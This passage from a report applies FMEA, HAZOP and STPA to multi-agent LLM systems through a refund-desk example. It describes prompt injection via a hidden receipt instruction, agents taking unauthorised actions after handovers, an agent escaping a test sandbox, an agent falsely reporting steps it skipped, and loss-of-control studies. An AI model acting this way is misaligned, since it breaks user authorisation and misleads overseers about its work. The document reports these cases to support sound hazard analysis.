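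These were mid-sized models that failed on more than a third of the tasks, so the rates probably don't carry over to stronger ones. When the researchers used Grok 4.5 as the first agent, it failed on only 1.7% of tasks, but both agents still failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 frontier models tested got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong (5.2%). That is about twice the rate predicted by a statistical model fitted to the average overlap between pairs, although 17 problems are few to base an estimate on. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, so buying models from several vendors is weak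 evidence that their failures will be independent.

Different models can still be useful checks on one another. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had agents on GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Qwen model read the official hazard codes for nine chemicals, ten times each, and took a majority vote. The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single agents, and no two agents failed on the same run. With so few chemicals, this could easily be luck. GPT-5-mini alone made no mistakes, so the vote did not clearly beat it.

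The vote failed once, in a way that a list of agents would leave out. A call to Gemini was lost, so the voting rule required the two remaining agents to agree, and one of them had omitted a code. Tunctürk and colleagues treat the voting rule as a component with its own failure rate, and the whole system's failure rate can't fall below it however many agents vote. They estimate that a voting rule that failed on 5% of cases would eliminate most of the vote's advantage over Gemini, the middle model.

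### Adapting the table to agents

These results suggest adding rows for things that lie between agents or that several agents share. For the refund desk, the new rows would include the following.

| New row | Failure mode | Effect | Evidence for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover from intake agent to policy agent | A condition gets lost | The shop pays before it has the goods | Repeated runs on messages that contain conditions |
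| Notes store | It slows down and all four agents retry | The store stays overloaded | Load test with every agent running |
| Model shared by policy and audit agents | It misreads the 30-day rule | The audit approves wrongful refusals | Cases with known answers, given to each agent separately |
| Rule that a human approves refunds above $500 | Several payments on one order exceed the limit | Nobody approves the total | Ledger totals for each order |

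The last row finally captures the split refund, but only because the analyst listed a rule as well as the components.

Handovers deserve their own rows because they can lose a user's restrictions even when nobody is attacking the system. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 600 office tasks in which the user reserved some actions for their own approval. For example, an agent asked to draft a referral letter could also see a tool for faxing it. A single agent took a reserved action on at most 1% of tasks. Teams with one level of supervisors did so on 2.7%, and teams with three levels on 19.8%. The deeper teams also had more agents and more handovers, so depth alone may not explain the increase.

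Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Checking every pending action against the user's original request reduced unauthorised actions for every set of models tested, and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points. Passing a list of permissions down the chain often blocked work that the user had asked for, and lowered task completion by up to 36.3 points. The control for a handover row should therefore be a check against the original request. At the refund desk, the payment agent would check the customer's own message, not the intake agent's summary.

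Handover rows also need pessimistic detection scores unless there is a specific check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that introduced faults into messages between agents across 29,000 runs. Of the resulting failures, 21% gave no immediate signal. The damage depended on how the agents were connected. Agents connected as equals still succeeded on 53% of tasks, because the correct information could arrive by another route, while agents in a sequence or hierarchy succeeded on about 3%. A redesign can therefore change the severity score that a failure mode deserves. Later agents may not repair the damage either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study by Barrak in which they corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

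A team can base occurrence scores on repeated runs instead of guessing. For example, it could give the intake agent 50 messages that contain conditions, run each 20 times, and count how often the condition disappears. It should record which messages fail as well as the total. In the chemicals study, Gemini failed on 7 of 87 runs, and all seven failures involved one chemical. Qwen failed on every run for three chemicals and on none for the others. A team learns much less from ten runs on one case than from one run on each of ten cases, and measuring rare failures takes far more cases and runs.

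The test cases must also resemble the messages the system will receive. If a share pₖ of real messages is of type k, and the agent fails on a fraction θₖ of that type, the overall failure rate is the sum of pₖθₖ over all types. Suppose the intake agent loses conditions in 8% of long messages and 1% of short ones. If 20% of messages are long, the overall rate is 2.4%, and if that share grows to 40%, the rate rises to 3.8% without any change to the agent.

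### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues propose a version of the method called AI-FMEA, which asks analysts to look for failures at four levels.

| Level | Examples of failures | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | Wrong prediction, invented content, broken data format | Validation, checking sources, monitoring for drift |
| 2. Operational loop | Wrong tool, outdated memory, endless retries, failure to stop | Validators, rollback, escalation to a person |
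| 3. Agentic conduct | Unauthorised action, dishonesty, breach of privacy | Minimal permissions, independent checks on actions, kill switches |
| 4. Network and governance | Details lost in handovers, agents failing together, cascades | Changing how agents connect, independent verification, preserving dissent |

Levels 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. Level 2 concerns whether the agent followed its own rules for checking and stopping, while level 3 concerns whether its actions stayed within what people had authorised. One incident can involve every level. In Pan and colleagues' example, an agent under test finds a route out of its sandbox (level 1), keeps going (level 2) and affects real systems (level 3), while the people running the test oversee it poorly (level 4).

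They also provide a table of twelve failure modes with typical causes, warning signs and controls, but no scores. Only two belong solely to level 4: information lost between agents, and group behaviour such as conformity or deadlock. The description of level 4 includes failures caused by a shared model, but the table has no row for them. A team that only copied the table could therefore miss the refund desk's miscount.

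The levels give analysts more places to look for failures, but don't describe which failures to look for. A lost condition fits level 4 and a retry storm starts at level 2. The split refund has no obvious place, because each payment is authorised but the total is not. Pan and colleagues suggest monitoring for sequences of actions that look ordinary individually but together go beyond the authorised task, which could catch the split refund in operation. They have not tested AI-FMEA on a multi-agent system. Their worked cases concern self-driving cars, an image classifier and a simulation of perception software.

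### FMEA as a filter for warnings

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) used severity ratings adapted from FMEA to sort warnings from a running system in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*. The system checked invoices, orders and bank statements for a financial audit. It was immature and had two known defects. It read every document as an invoice, and the stage that should have compared documents received nothing to compare. Four of the five researchers work at a vendor, Reins AI.

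The researchers invented 120 companies. For 100 of them, they ran the system once on clean documents and once on documents with a planted error, such as a wrong total. The other 20 had only a clean run, for 220 runs in all. Three kinds of monitor produced very different patterns of warnings. The table gives the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the number of warnings per run divided by the mean.

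| Monitor | What it compares | Warnings per run | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-run (main monitor) | Extracted data with each document | 45.7 | 0.02 |
| Cross-run | One run with the others | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| Structural | Documents expected with documents processed | 1.0 | 0.00 |

A coefficient near zero suggests a defect that affects every run in the same way, like the invoice mistake. Repeated testing is most useful when the coefficient is high, which suggests that the behaviour changes between runs.

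Boston and colleagues had expected variation to distinguish runs with planted errors from clean runs, but the monitors produced indistinguishable patterns for both. The system misread the documents so consistently that the planted errors made no visible difference. A permanent fault can hide others, which is a further problem with considering faults one at a time. A team that estimated occurrence from this system's warnings would have learned nothing about how often the planted errors occurred.

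The monitors produced 10,453 warnings. The severity rules sent 243 of them to people and left the other 10,210 to automatic tracking, which cut reviewers' work 43-fold. This reduction is weak evidence of how well the rules chose, because the sorting followed a severity level that the researchers had suggested for each monitor in advance. Of the 243 warnings, 220 came from the structural monitor, which was reacting to hidden files that the simulator had wrongly counted as documents.

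The rules also failed to send the most damaging known defect to a person. The defect was reading every document as an invoice, and it generated 10,057 warnings, all rated "marginal". Grouping identical warnings into one row and rating the severity of the whole group would have shown reviewers a single defect that affected every run.

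## HAZOP applied to messages between agents

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what flows between the parts of a system, so it includes handovers between agents from the beginning. An FMEA table includes them only if an analyst thinks to add them.

The British chemical company ICI developed HAZOP in the early 1960s. According to ASEMS's *HAZOP*, part of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, ICI had concluded that the quality of its plant reviews depended too much on who took part. Haugen and Rausand date the groundwork to 1963 and the first published guide to 1977. The method spread through the chemical industry after an explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974.

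### How a study works

BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British edition of an international standard, sets out the procedure. A newer edition, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), has replaced it but keeps its two tables of guide words. A team of usually four to seven people, with a leader who has little connection to the design, works through these steps:

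1. Divide the design into parts, or nodes, small enough that the team can say what each one is for.
2. Write down each node's design intent, meaning the behaviour that the designer wants from it.
3. Pick out the attributes that matter, such as flow, temperature or pressure.
4. Combine each attribute with each guide word to suggest deviations from the intent, and skip combinations that make no sense.
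5. For each credible deviation, look for causes and consequences, list the existing safeguards, and record any action that somebody needs to take.

ASEMS gives the example of a tanker that pumps fuel to a ship through a hose. "Reverse" and "flow" together suggest that fuel could run backwards. The team works out that this could happen when the crew disconnects the hose, spilling fuel on the ship and perhaps into the sea. The existing safeguard is for an operator to close a valve before the crew disconnects the hose. The team recommends adding a one-way valve.

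In an FMEA, the team starts each row with a failed component and works forward to the effects. In a HAZOP, as BSI explains, the team starts with a deviation and works both back to its causes and forward to its effects, so it can write down a deviation before anyone knows what might cause it.

The standard has eleven guide words. The examples here come from the refund desk.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
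|---|---|---|
| No | None of the intent happens | No approval request reaches the employee |
| More | Too much of something | The payment request is for $2,000 instead of $200 |
| Less | Too little of something | The payment request is for $20 |
| As well as | The intent happens, and so does something else | The summary also contains an instruction |
| Part of | Only some of the intent happens | The summary lacks the customer's condition |
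| Reverse | The opposite happens | A refusal arrives as an approval |
| Other than | Something completely different happens | The summary describes another customer's order |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | The approval request arrives before the office opens |
| Late | Too late by the clock | The approval arrives when the payment agent has stopped waiting |
| Before | Too soon in the sequence | The payment request arrives before the policy decision |
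| After | Too late in the sequence | The customer's correction arrives after the payment |

### Message channels as nodes

For a system of agents, the natural node is a message channel. The refund desk has eight if the analyst treats the notes store as one:

- customer to intake agent
- intake agent to policy agent
- policy agent to payment agent
- payment agent to employee
- employee to payment agent
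- payment agent to payment tool
- policy agent to audit agent
- all agents to and from the notes store

Most of what can go wrong with a message involves five attributes: content, certainty (how sure the sender appears to be), authority (what the message allows or requires the recipient to do), timing and recipient.

For example, the channel from the intake agent to the policy agent could have this intent: "For each customer message, the intake agent sends the policy agent one summary before any decision is made. The summary includes everything relevant to the refund, separates facts from guesses, and gives no instructions." A worksheet for this channel might include these rows.

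| Attribute and guide word | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content, part of | The summary omits "once the shop has them" | Long message | The shop pays before it has the goods | Audit agent, but it reads the same summary | Payment agent checks the customer's own message |
| Content, as well as | The summary includes "mark this order as eligible" | The customer hid the instruction in a receipt, and the intake agent copied it | The policy agent obeys and approves the refund | None | Label copied text as a quotation, and take eligibility facts from the order record |
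| Certainty, more | A guessed delivery date appears as a fact | The customer wrote "about three weeks ago" | The policy agent miscounts the 30 days | None | Take the date from the order record |
| Authority, more | "The customer is owed $200" reads like a decision | The intake agent exceeds its role | The policy agent approves without checking | None | Ban verdicts from summaries |
| Timing, before | The summary goes out before the customer's second message arrives | The customer corrects the request | The shop refunds the wrong item | None | Check for new messages before paying |
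| Recipient, as well as | The payment agent also reads the summary | All agents share the notes store | It pays before the policy agent has decided | Payment agent's instructions | Payment tool demands a decision number |

An analyst who asks what happens if only part of the summary arrives will quickly find the lost condition. The guide word "as well as" leads to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in data that an agent will read. The authority row describes a failure like the one at Hugging Face, where an agent treated another agent's "GO" as permission. The guide word "no" is useful because it covers messages that an agent never sends, which someone labeling the log would miss.

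### The cost of being systematic

Eight channels, five attributes and eleven guide words give 8 × 5 × 11 = 440 deviations. Some are meaningless, such as "part of" applied to timing, but the team has to look at each combination to find out which. At five minutes each, the study would take about 37 hours, or more than 180 person-hours for a team of five. Treating each agent's link to the notes store as a separate channel would raise the total to 605 deviations.

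Most combinations can matter. Hawkins describes a study of a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane, in which applying 7 guide words to 24 functions (168 combinations) yielded 113 hazardous malfunctions. ASEMS lists the labour involved as a disadvantage of the method. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) explored using a language model for some of it.

### Hazards that need two deviations

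Like FMEA, HAZOP normally considers one problem at a time, so the team can overestimate its safeguards against two agents failing together. When the team considers a wrong decision by the policy agent, it lists "audit agent checks decisions" as a safeguard. When it considers a wrong verdict by the audit agent, the consequence looks mild because the policy agent's decision was presumably right. Both rows look tolerable, but if both agents miscount the 30 days in the same way, neither will catch the other's error.

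*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving factory vehicle that makes a dangerous navigation error about once in ten years. Four safeguards reduce the estimated rate of collisions to one in a million per year, against a target of one in 100,000. One safeguard is software that detects anomalies, with a 1 in 10 chance of failing. Chambers, a scientist at the UK Health and Safety Executive, notes that this software could fail together with the main AI if both learned from similar data. If it failed every time the main AI did, the estimated rate would be one in 100,000, leaving no margin below the target.

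Studying every pair of deviations is not realistic. With 440 deviations there are 440 × 439 ÷ 2 = 96,580 pairs, and discussing each for five minutes would take the team about four years of 40-hour weeks. Testers with a running system can cover pairs faster, because covering arrays let one run test many of them. For hazards that involve several parts, BSI recommends following up with other methods such as fault tree analysis, in which analysts start with a bad outcome and work down to the events that could produce it. An AND gate marks events that must happen together. For the refund desk, the outcome "a wrongful refusal stands" would sit above an AND gate with two inputs, a wrong refusal and an audit that approves it.

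The fault tree helps only if somebody has already picked the right outcome. It also needs a note that one misreading can cause both inputs.

HAZOP misses the split refund for a different reason. Each $450 request can match its channel's intent, so there may be no deviation to find. BSI advises teams to trace the implications of a deviation from one part to the next, and admits that in practice they frequently don't. But tracing would only help a team that had already found a deviation.

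### Channels that nobody drew

According to BSI, a HAZOP covers only what appears on the design representation, so even a flawless study of OpenAI's intended test system would have missed the agents' improvised message board.

Applying the guide word "as well as" to a message's recipient helps a little, because it prompts the team to ask who else can read the message. But the team can ask this only about messages it knows of. As a safer starting point, engineers can draw a diagram from the agents' permissions and from logs of a working copy of the system, then compare it with the official design. Any link that appears in only one of the two should be its own node.

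### Robots, an underwater vehicle and a quarry

The published method closest to the message worksheet is HAZOP-UML. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) applies guide words to diagrams in UML, a standard notation software engineers use to draw a system's tasks, messages and states. Each message has five attributes: its order among the other messages, its timing, its sender and receiver, the condition for sending it, and its contents. One analyst does most of the work, and experts on the system check it.

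Guiochet reports results for three robots. The hazard totals also include hazards from the analysis of tasks, while the other columns cover messages only.

| Robot | Messages | Deviations considered | Judged meaningful | Led to a recommendation | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot with an arm | 91 | 1,397 | 589 | 274 | 21 |
| Walking aid for patients | 52 | 676 | 163 | 85 | 16 |
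| Factory co-worker | 122 | 2,196 | 87 | 36 | 28 |

Each study took less than half a person-month, so the effort looks manageable. The share of deviations the analyst judged meaningful ranged from 42% for the first robot to 4% for the third, though Guiochet describes the three systems as nearly equal in complexity. Each robot had a different analyst, which may explain much of the gap. The study with the fewest meaningful deviations also found the most hazards, so a long worksheet is poor evidence of good coverage.

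For the walking aid, Guiochet compared the HAZOP-UML results with those of an earlier workshop between a safety analyst and robotics experts. The workshop had found 6 of the 16 hazards, and HAZOP-UML found all 16. One of the ten new hazards was that the robot might get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. It came up only once among more than a thousand deviations, which is a reason to go through all of them. The comparison is encouraging, but it is small, and there was no independent list of the robot's real hazards to check the results against.

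The results may not carry over to teams of agents. In the detailed figures for the first robot, the analyst never used the guide words for sender and receiver, because the study involved one robot and one person. Guiochet expects those words to matter most when a robot communicates with several others, which is the usual situation for agents. "As well as", applied to message contents, produced only 2 meaningful deviations out of 71, while "other than" produced 98 out of 112. "As well as" should produce a much higher share for language-model agents, because an agent may act on any text it receives, while a robot typically receives a value such as a force or a position. Guiochet also admits that the diagrams leave out conditions such as poor light, that the method covers only hazards from the robot's tasks, and that turning table rows into a clear list of hazards takes considerable expertise.

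Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, tried to reach causes inside the AI. Their system was an underwater vehicle that finds a dock by camera, and they studied it on three levels:

- On the level of the whole vehicle, "no" data from the camera could lead to an erratic course, so they suggested acoustic guidance as a backup.
- On the level of the model's development, a "wrong" label in the training data could make the vehicle worse at recognising objects.
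- On the level of the model's internal layers, a "wrong" setting could lose information from the image.

They added the guide words "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (for attacks on data) and "incapable" (for data that people cannot label).

Qi and colleagues connect the levels by looking for matching guide words. For example, "no localisation" on a lower level might explain "no action" on the top one. They admit this works only in the ideal case, because experts often choose different words for the same cause. They also tried a network of probabilities, but its numbers are illustrative. The published example covers the vehicle's perception but not its motion planning.

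A second level would still help at the refund desk. If the model shared by the policy and audit agents has its own node, applying the guide word "other than" to how it interprets "30 days" gives one deviation that affects two channels. The shop can't go much deeper, because the training data and labels belong to the vendor.

The system in the quarry study is the most like a team of agents. Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat, in *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, examined eight systems at an electric quarry, including self-driving haulers, a wheel loader, crushers and the site management system that gives haulers their missions. The deviations included a loader's position arriving late, a mission going to the wrong hauler, and a wrong route taking a hauler into an area where people are working. They then built fault trees for human injury, machine damage and mission failure,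 and judged communication failure to be the most vulnerable event. They gave no probabilities to support that ranking and describe the work as a first step.

Two details of the study could mislead anyone who copies it. The study listed a wrong command from a person as one cause of the wrong route, and recommended an efficient networking protocol. The protocol would deliver the command more reliably but wouldn't correct it. Messages between agents mostly fail in this way, arriving intact but with the wrong meaning. Ul Muram and colleagues also removed events that occurred several times in the fault trees, to avoid errors. A shared cause appears in a fault tree as the same event on several branches, so removing repeated events could hide the common-cause failures that matter most for agents running on the same model.

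HAZOP studies of language-model agents seem to be rare. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP as a risk management strategy for systems built on language models. The nearest recent worked case is probably Chambers' analysis of a factory vehicle, which adds guide words such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". Applying "misinterpretation", for example, raised the possibility that the vehicle could mistake a reflective floor for open space. The worksheet is conceptual, and Chambers calls the adapted methods an initial step. Guide words like these are easy to apply, but they name failures that people already know about. The general guide word "more", applied to certainty, also covers overconfidence, and a team that uses general words may think of failures that nobody has listed yet.

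### When there is no clear design intent

A deviation is a departure from an intent, and many agents don't have a precise one. An assistant that will do whatever a user asks, for example, has no intent precise enough to record on a worksheet. *ARGOS* (2026) makes a related objection to automated hazard analysis for robots, arguing that existing tools start from a fixed list of functions such as "navigate" and "lift", while a user's open-ended instruction can create behaviour that is on no list. The paper is promoting its own alternative, but the problem it describes is real.

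Writing down the intent may be part of what makes HAZOP useful. If the refund desk's team writes "refuse refunds after 30 days", somebody is likely to ask "30 days from what?", and the answer gives testers a case to try on both agents. If the team writes "a human approves any refund above $500", somebody might ask whether the limit applies to each payment or to the whole order. By asking that, the team finds that a large refund could be split into smaller payments that need no approval, a hazard it could not have found with guide words while the intent was vague. Chemical plants have a milder problem with incomplete intents. BSI observes that most written intents cover only normal operation, and it tells the study leader to check the intent before the team starts.

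This reply works best for channels, because a team can say what a summary must contain even if nobody can specify everything the policy agent should do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that agents pass each other structured data instead of a paragraph, such as an insurance claim with fields for the claim number, policy number, date, amount and documents. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) recommends defining the required fields in formal schemas and automatically checking every message against them.

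A schema can also make things worse. The insurance example has no field for conditions, so the system would lose a customer's "only once you have the goods" every time instead of occasionally. Even if the schema had such a field, the intake agent could wrongly fill it with "none", and the message would still pass the check. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) similarly warns that a system can preserve the meaning of a message and still get the meaning wrong. The team should apply "part of" to the schema before applying it to any message.

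Where designers have no clear intent, a team can define deviations by other people's expectations. *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* (Menon and Rainer, 2025) uses what users expect. In a trial workshop, five people studied an assistive robot and found hazards that the usual lists omit, such as a user's loss of confidence. They ran out of time before trying every combination, and all of them found the discussion after the guide words the most useful part. The trial had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much the guide words contributed. At the refund desk, a customer who reads "30 days" probably expects the count to start when the parcel arrives, so the miscount is a deviation by this standard even if the agents' instructions never mention delivery.

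The objection is stronger for agents that choose whom to contact and what to send. They have no stable set of channels to divide into nodes, and a worksheet would describe only the channels they used last time. HAZOP therefore suits a system like the refund desk, with fixed handovers and a narrow purpose, much better than a loose group of general-purpose agents.

Even at the refund desk, the intent has to allow for agents that vary from run to run. The intake agent might keep a customer's condition on 97 runs out of 100, and the team has to decide whether that counts as a deviation. It can put a rate in the intent, such as "at least 999 summaries in 1,000 keep the customer's conditions", and turn the worksheet row into a check on logged messages. The team also needs to repeat the study. BSI recommends considering a HAZOP before any change that could affect safety, and reviewing the system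 periodically for "creeping change". A new version of the model doesn't alter the diagram, so the shop has to decide in advance that it counts as a change.

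## STPA and unsafe control among agents

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the outcomes that people want to prevent and identifies who or what is supposed to prevent them. It can find hazards in a design that works exactly as intended, because it doesn't require a failed part, as FMEA does, or a departure from the design intent, as HAZOP does.

The theory behind the method, which Leveson calls STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is anything that directs something else, such as a pilot, a thermostat or an AI agent. It gives commands, which STPA calls control actions, and receives feedback. It chooses commands based partly on its process model, its belief about the state of what it controls. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, which can occur even when no part has broken.

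Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors normally also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements did not mention this. The software therefore registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. No component had failed, but the software's process model was wrong. The refund desk's lost condition works in much the same way, because the policy agent's process model wrongly indicates that the shop already has the headphones.

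### The refund desk in four steps

The first step is to list the losses that matter and the hazards that could lead to them. For the refund desk, two losses and three hazards are enough:

- L-1: The shop loses money.
- L-2: Customers lose money they are owed.
- H-1: The shop pays out money without the approval its rules require (L-1).
- H-2: The shop pays a refund that it does not owe, or does not owe yet (L-1).
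- H-3: The shop refuses or delays a refund that it owes (L-2).

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the hazard should define what unsafe means. The team then reverses each hazard to get a constraint, so H-1 becomes "A human must approve any refund above $500 before the shop pays any of it."

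In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what feedback each controller receives. Command arrows point down and feedback arrows point up. The same information fits in a table.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Payment agent | Approve or reject a refund above $500 | Approval requests from the payment agent |
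| Policy agent | Payment agent | Approve or refuse a refund | None about what the payment agent pays |
| Payment agent | Payment tool | Pay | A receipt for each payment |
| All four agents | Notes store | Read and write notes | The store's replies |
| Audit agent | No other agent | None | A sample of the policy agent's decisions |

Drawing the structure can be enough to expose a flaw. Here, the employee is supposed to control the payment agent but hears about a large refund only if the payment agent reports it. The audit agent receives information about bad decisions but has no way to act on it.

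The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some context. They fall into four types, one for each column of the next table.

| Control action | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee approves or rejects | No decision when the payments on one order total more than $500 (H-1) | Approves a refund that the shop does not owe (H-2) | Decides after the money has gone (H-1) | Not applicable |
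| Policy agent approves or refuses | No decision on a valid request (H-3) | Refuses a customer who is within 30 days of delivery (H-3) | Approves before the goods arrive (H-2) | Not applicable |
| Payment agent pays | Does not pay an approved refund (H-3) | Pays when the order's total exceeds $500 and nobody has approved it (H-1) | Pays before the policy decision (H-2) | Keeps resending a payment that has gone through (H-2) |
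| Agents read and write notes | Misses a note that the goods have not arrived (H-2) | Writes a false delivery date (H-3) | Reads a note before its correction (H-2) | All agents keep retrying when the store is overloaded (H-3) |

The context is the important part of each entry, because the same $450 payment can be safe in one context and unsafe in another. The table has 16 cells, compared with 440 combinations in the HAZOP, although one cell can hold several contexts. It includes versions of all four of the refund desk's failures, but this is an easy test because anyone filling in the table already knows those failures.

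The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe control action could happen and how a safe command could fail to take effect. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) divides these loss scenarios into four classes. The employee's decision on a $900 refund illustrates them.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The controller has correct feedback but acts wrongly | A request for $900 arrives and the employee overlooks it |
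| 2 | The controller's feedback is missing or wrong | The payment agent never asks for approval |
| 3 | The command does not get through | The employee rejects the refund, but the payment agent has stopped waiting |
| 4 | The command gets through but has the wrong effect | The payment agent receives the rejection and pays anyway |

The split refund belongs to class 2. The team now has to ask why the payment agent made no request. The agent compares each payment with the $500 limit, and neither $450 payment exceeds it. The cause is that the agent's instructions apply the limit to each payment, while the shop's rule applies it to the whole refund. The agent can't detect this mismatch because its process model covers only the current payment and its receipts don't show a total.

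The obvious fix is for the payment tool to keep a total for each order and block any payment that would take the total above $500 without an approval number. The tool has to check and update the total in a single operation. Otherwise it could check two $450 payments that arrive together against a total of zero and allow both. The team also needs to decide how the limit applies when a customer returns items from two orders in one message, because separate totals might still let the shop pay $900 without approval.

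Thomas reports that in every trial over eight years, sorting scenarios into these classes has revealed causes that analysts had overlooked. He developed the scheme, so this is not independent evidence. He also lists drawbacks, including more rules to learn and longer training.

### From constraints to rules for tools

A constraint is useful only if it is enforced, and a prompt instruction enforces it weakly because a stochastic agent may ignore it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes using STPA to derive rules that software outside the agent can enforce.

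Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals the reason. The calendar and email tools both work as they should, and nobody is attacking the system.

Doshi and colleagues start with what people value (privacy, timely notice) and derive losses, then requirements, then rules precise enough for a program to check. Their four kinds of rule would also suit the refund desk.

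| Kind of rule | Calendar agent | Refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Private details can't go to people who lack access to them | No payment can take an order's total above $500 without an approval number |
| Must | Each change to an event leads to one email to every attendee | Each payment updates the order's total |
| Allow | The first email to each attendee after a change needs no confirmation | Payments for returned goods go ahead while the total is $500 or less |
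| Confirm | The user decides whether an email may include private details | An employee decides on anything above $500 |

The enforcing software needs information about which data is private, which sources are trusted, and what each tool can do. Doshi and colleagues propose that tools supply this information as labels through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. They tested the idea in Alloy, a program that searches a formal model for sequences of steps that violate a stated requirement. Alloy quickly found a sequence that leaked private data when the model had no enforcement rules, but found none once the rules were added. The agent could still reschedule an event and notify people under the rules.

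This guarantee covers only the sequences Alloy searched, which were up to a fixed length in a model of the system, and it depends on correct labels. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would block real tool calls. Rules can also conflict. One cautious option the researchers mention is to block all emails after the agent has listed the user's events. But an agent has to list events to find a scheduling clash, so it could then never send the notices that another rule requires.

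The paper's version of STPA also leaves out the control structure and goes almost directly from losses to requirements. That may be enough for one agent with three tools. It would be riskier for the refund desk, where the missing approval becomes obvious only when someone asks how the employee would find out about the $900.

### Applications to AI systems

Rismani and colleagues did some of the early work adapting STPA to AI. They studied the sepsis tool for premature babies, the image generators, and software that sets insulin doses. For each system, they drew three control diagrams covering development as well as use. The unsafe control actions fell into three groups: malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of communication or coordination. A common cause was missing feedback between teams, such as when developers trained a model on data that another group had collected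 earlier for its own purposes.

The sepsis tool also shows why it can be hard to say who controls whom. If doctors may ignore an alert, the alert is feedback and the doctor is in control. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the tool controls the doctor, even though the software is the same. Analysts of agent systems face the same question whenever one agent "advises" another. At the refund desk, the policy agent's approval is effectively a command, because the payment agent pays without checking it.

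Rismani and colleagues show that STPA's concepts fit AI systems, but they do not show how many hazards the method finds. The lead author carried out the analyses and checked them against published research and with experts, without a separate list of hazards for comparison.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, applied a modified STPA to a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. Using a language model for much of the listing, they identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. They say they would not have thought of some hazards otherwise, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. They then designed controls for three of the 50 and analysed those controls too. One control was a dashboard for monitoring the system, and the analysis showed that nothing in the design ensured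 anyone would look at it.

Fifty hazards is far more than Leveson and Thomas recommend, and some of them are not hazards in their sense. One of them, the lack of a central dashboard, is a missing safeguard rather than a dangerous state. Treating a missing safeguard as a hazard can commit a team to one solution before it has worked out the problem. The trail study is still useful because it shows that STPA can examine the safeguards themselves, including the people meant to operate them.

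*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines something closer to a composed AI system. It applies STPA to an AI tool for safety analysis whose controllers include a language model, a layer of validators, a voting mechanism, an export gate and an engineer. One of the hazards is that a report goes out by email before anyone has resolved its validation errors. This could happen even when each part does its own job, if nothing makes the export wait for the validators.

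Other researchers have used STPA to study how people could lose control of AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use it to organise the contributing factors. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA, FRAM and a related method, STECA, to a coding agent inside an AI company.

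A different approach is to accept that agents will make mistakes and design the system around those mistakes, as safety engineers already do for people. In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) take a standard list of twelve causes of human error and look for the equivalent of each in AI agents. Fatigue, for example, corresponds to a task that needs more context than the agent can process, and pressure corresponds to putting speed ahead of accuracy. They also describe an agent that completes only the first and last of five steps but reports that it has done all five.

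Bellay and colleagues argue for the approach but did not carry out a full STPA, so they have not tested it. Their list would be most useful in step four, when a team is trying to explain why an agent might give a bad command. One entry, the "mosaic action", fits the split refund particularly well. It is a set of steps that are each harmless but together do something the rules forbid. They suggest having a separate agent review plans for such combinations, but for the refund desk, adding up the payments in ordinary code would be simpler and more reliable.

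### Google's experience

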